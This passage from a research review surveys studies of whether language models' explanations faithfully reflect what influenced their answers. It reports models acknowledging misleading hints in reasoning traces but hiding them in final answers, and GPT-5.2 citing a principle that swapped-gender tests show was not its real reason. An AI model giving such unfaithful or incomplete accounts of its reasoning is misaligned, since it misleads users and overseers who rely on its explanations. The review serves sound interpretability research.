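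The professor's hint shows how much the result depends on the grading. The keyword method counts any mention of the professor's opinion. Claude had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint, so it could reject a trace that mentioned the professor but presented the answer as its own calculation. A mention is enough for someone scanning traces for signs of outside influence. The stricter standard is better for judging whether a trace explains what caused the answer, because mentioning a hint and then claiming to have ignored it would be misleading.

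With Claude as the judge, the models acknowledged 70% of influential hints overall, with rates ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56% and 81%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so the difference doesn't show that the model improved.

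By a keyword count, the hint was mentioned in 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognized. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

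These rates may not apply to helpful hints. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most useful context in a real prompt resembles a helpful hint.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out much of what happens inside a transformer. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Macar and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a hint can bias many steps slightly, so there may be no single step at which it determined the answer.

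This is a good reason not to dismiss the rest of a trace when it omits a hint. But the omission is still a serious failure for attribution, because the test counts only cases in which adding the hint changed the answer.

### Using explanations to predict behavior

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, raise a different objection to hint tests: the tests stop working once models stop following misleading hints. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it does "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Hint tests still work on open models. In Young's study, the average hint changed 20% to 45% of the answers, depending on the model.

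Their alternative is to check whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient and guesses what the first model will say. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The similar patients are real records that differ in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The normalized simulatability gain is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

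$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 87%, the gain is 0.07 / 0.20 = 35%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. Random variation in the models' answers makes a perfect score impossible, but it doesn't account for most of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 36%, whereas a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%.

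Part of the benefit could come from any sensible explanation of the same answer. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Models explained | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
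| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which suggests that they contain some information an outsider doesn't have. But the other model's explanations provided about 90% of the gain. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from describing a reasonable basis for the answer, and only a small part from self-knowledge.

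Some explanations made the predictions worse. For 5% to 15% of the questions, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, so the principle, though plausible, can't have been the whole reason.

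The gains were smallest for such moral dilemmas, at 6% on average, and largest for diabetes diagnosis, at 43%. The tests covered only yes-or-no decisions in which the models had no obvious reason to hide anything. The researchers note that good average results may not be enough where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

### Training models to report their influences

Removal tests can also provide training data for better self-explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

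The trained model got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although removing the hint changed the answer in about half. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to predict Qwen's behavior, was right 58.1% of the time. Qwen's advantage suggests that the training draws on something inside the model. However, Qwen might make its predictions by working out how it would answer the question without the hint, which doesn't require any record of how it reached its original answer.

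Such training changes the model, so the model may learn to explain how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior while penalizing changes in its answers. Its answers still shifted somewhat. When the old and new behavior required different explanations, the model described the new behavior in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgments about Reddit users and 63% for refusals.

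Without the penalty, the model described its old behavior better than its new behavior. The penalty also strengthened the connection inside the model between its answers and its explanations. When Guo and colleagues copied internal values from one prompt's run into another's, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it.

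In both studies, the question names the cue (for example, "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?"), so the model doesn't have to find it in the prompt. To use this method on a 98-sentence document, someone would have to ask about each sentence separately or already suspect the right one.

It is also unclear how far such training generalizes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report signals from their own internal states. Causal bypass is a failure in which training or prompting changes the report without acting through the internal state. Changing the internal signals directly during training made the reports more accurate. The skill carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers that the training hadn't included.

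### Whether removal is a fair test of an explanation

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests which alter the input do not suit self-explanations at all. They give several reasons:

- **Randomness.** The same prompt can produce different answers and different explanations, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the edit.
- **Sensitivity to wording.** Removing a comma can change the output, even though the comma played no part in the reasoning.
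- **In-weight knowledge.** A model may give the same answer after the relevant words are gone, because it can fall back on what it learned in training.
- **Artificial text.** An unnatural input can make a model refuse, while text written by another model may contain patterns that it can exploit.

Better test design can address these problems. Researchers can handle randomness by sampling many answers or by measuring the log-probability of a fixed response. They can account for sensitivity to wording by comparing the effect of each edit with the effects of random edits of the same size. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial text by using real patient records.

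The hardest problem is knowledge stored in the model's weights, which can let the model give the same answer after words are deleted. As in the jigsaw example near the start, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model used those words when they were there. Still, Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

The four problems also affect removal tests of gradients, attention and Shapley values. If they made it impossible to tell what influenced an answer, no one could tell whether a self-explanation was right. The objection is stronger when the model gives its reasons in free text, since the prompt may contain no words that correspond to "not taking active measures". Testing such an explanation's predictions on new cases works better than deleting words.

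The paper also argues that real introspection is unlikely because models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. The results on trained models and on swapped explanations suggest that this is too strong, although the advantage without special training is small. The paper mainly proposes judging explanations by whether they help people act, for instance by giving a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis. Such arguments can be useful even if they played no part in the model's answer. But the researchers agree that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so an explanation of what caused the answer still has to be faithful, even if it is useful.

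### When to ask and when to measure

Asking the model can produce explanations that scores on the input can't express. For example, a model can answer that it rejected a contract because a termination clause was missing, while a removal test can't score a clause that isn't there. The model can also state a rule that applies to other cases, and the user can ask follow-up questions. However, a plausible explanation may be false, and the user can't tell from the explanation alone.

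Measuring each source's effect on the output can reveal influences missing from the model's explanation, such as a biased hint or an instruction hidden in a document. This makes measuring better than asking the model when investigating errors and attacks, because the model's explanation may itself be wrong or manipulated. But measuring only gives a number for each source, and a person still has to work out why that source mattered.

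Asking the model can also be combined with measuring influence directly. Someone with a 98-sentence document could ask the model which three sentences mattered most to its answer, then score the same answer twice, once without those sentences and once with only those sentences. If the answer becomes unlikely without them and stays likely with only them, the model's list is probably good. If the answer stays likely without them, the list may have missed something, or the model may be able to produce the answer without the document. A method such as ContextCite could then search the remaining sentences. When the list is good, this takes one short response and about three forward passes, compared with 32 passes for ContextCite.

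Evidence on current frontier models is thin. The direct comparisons between asking a model what influenced it and removing text to measure the effect used ChatGPT in 2023 or open models of at most 70 billion parameters. Mayne and colleagues tested the leading models of late 2025, but newer models have since been released, and the tests didn't measure the influence of individual passages. Hint tests are harder to interpret on closed models that show only a summary of their reasoning, because the summary may leave out a hint that the full trace mentions. The studies that trained models to report the effect of a hint mainly used models of about 8 billion parameters. None of these studies asked a current frontier model which passages in a long document influenced its answer and then removed those passages to check.
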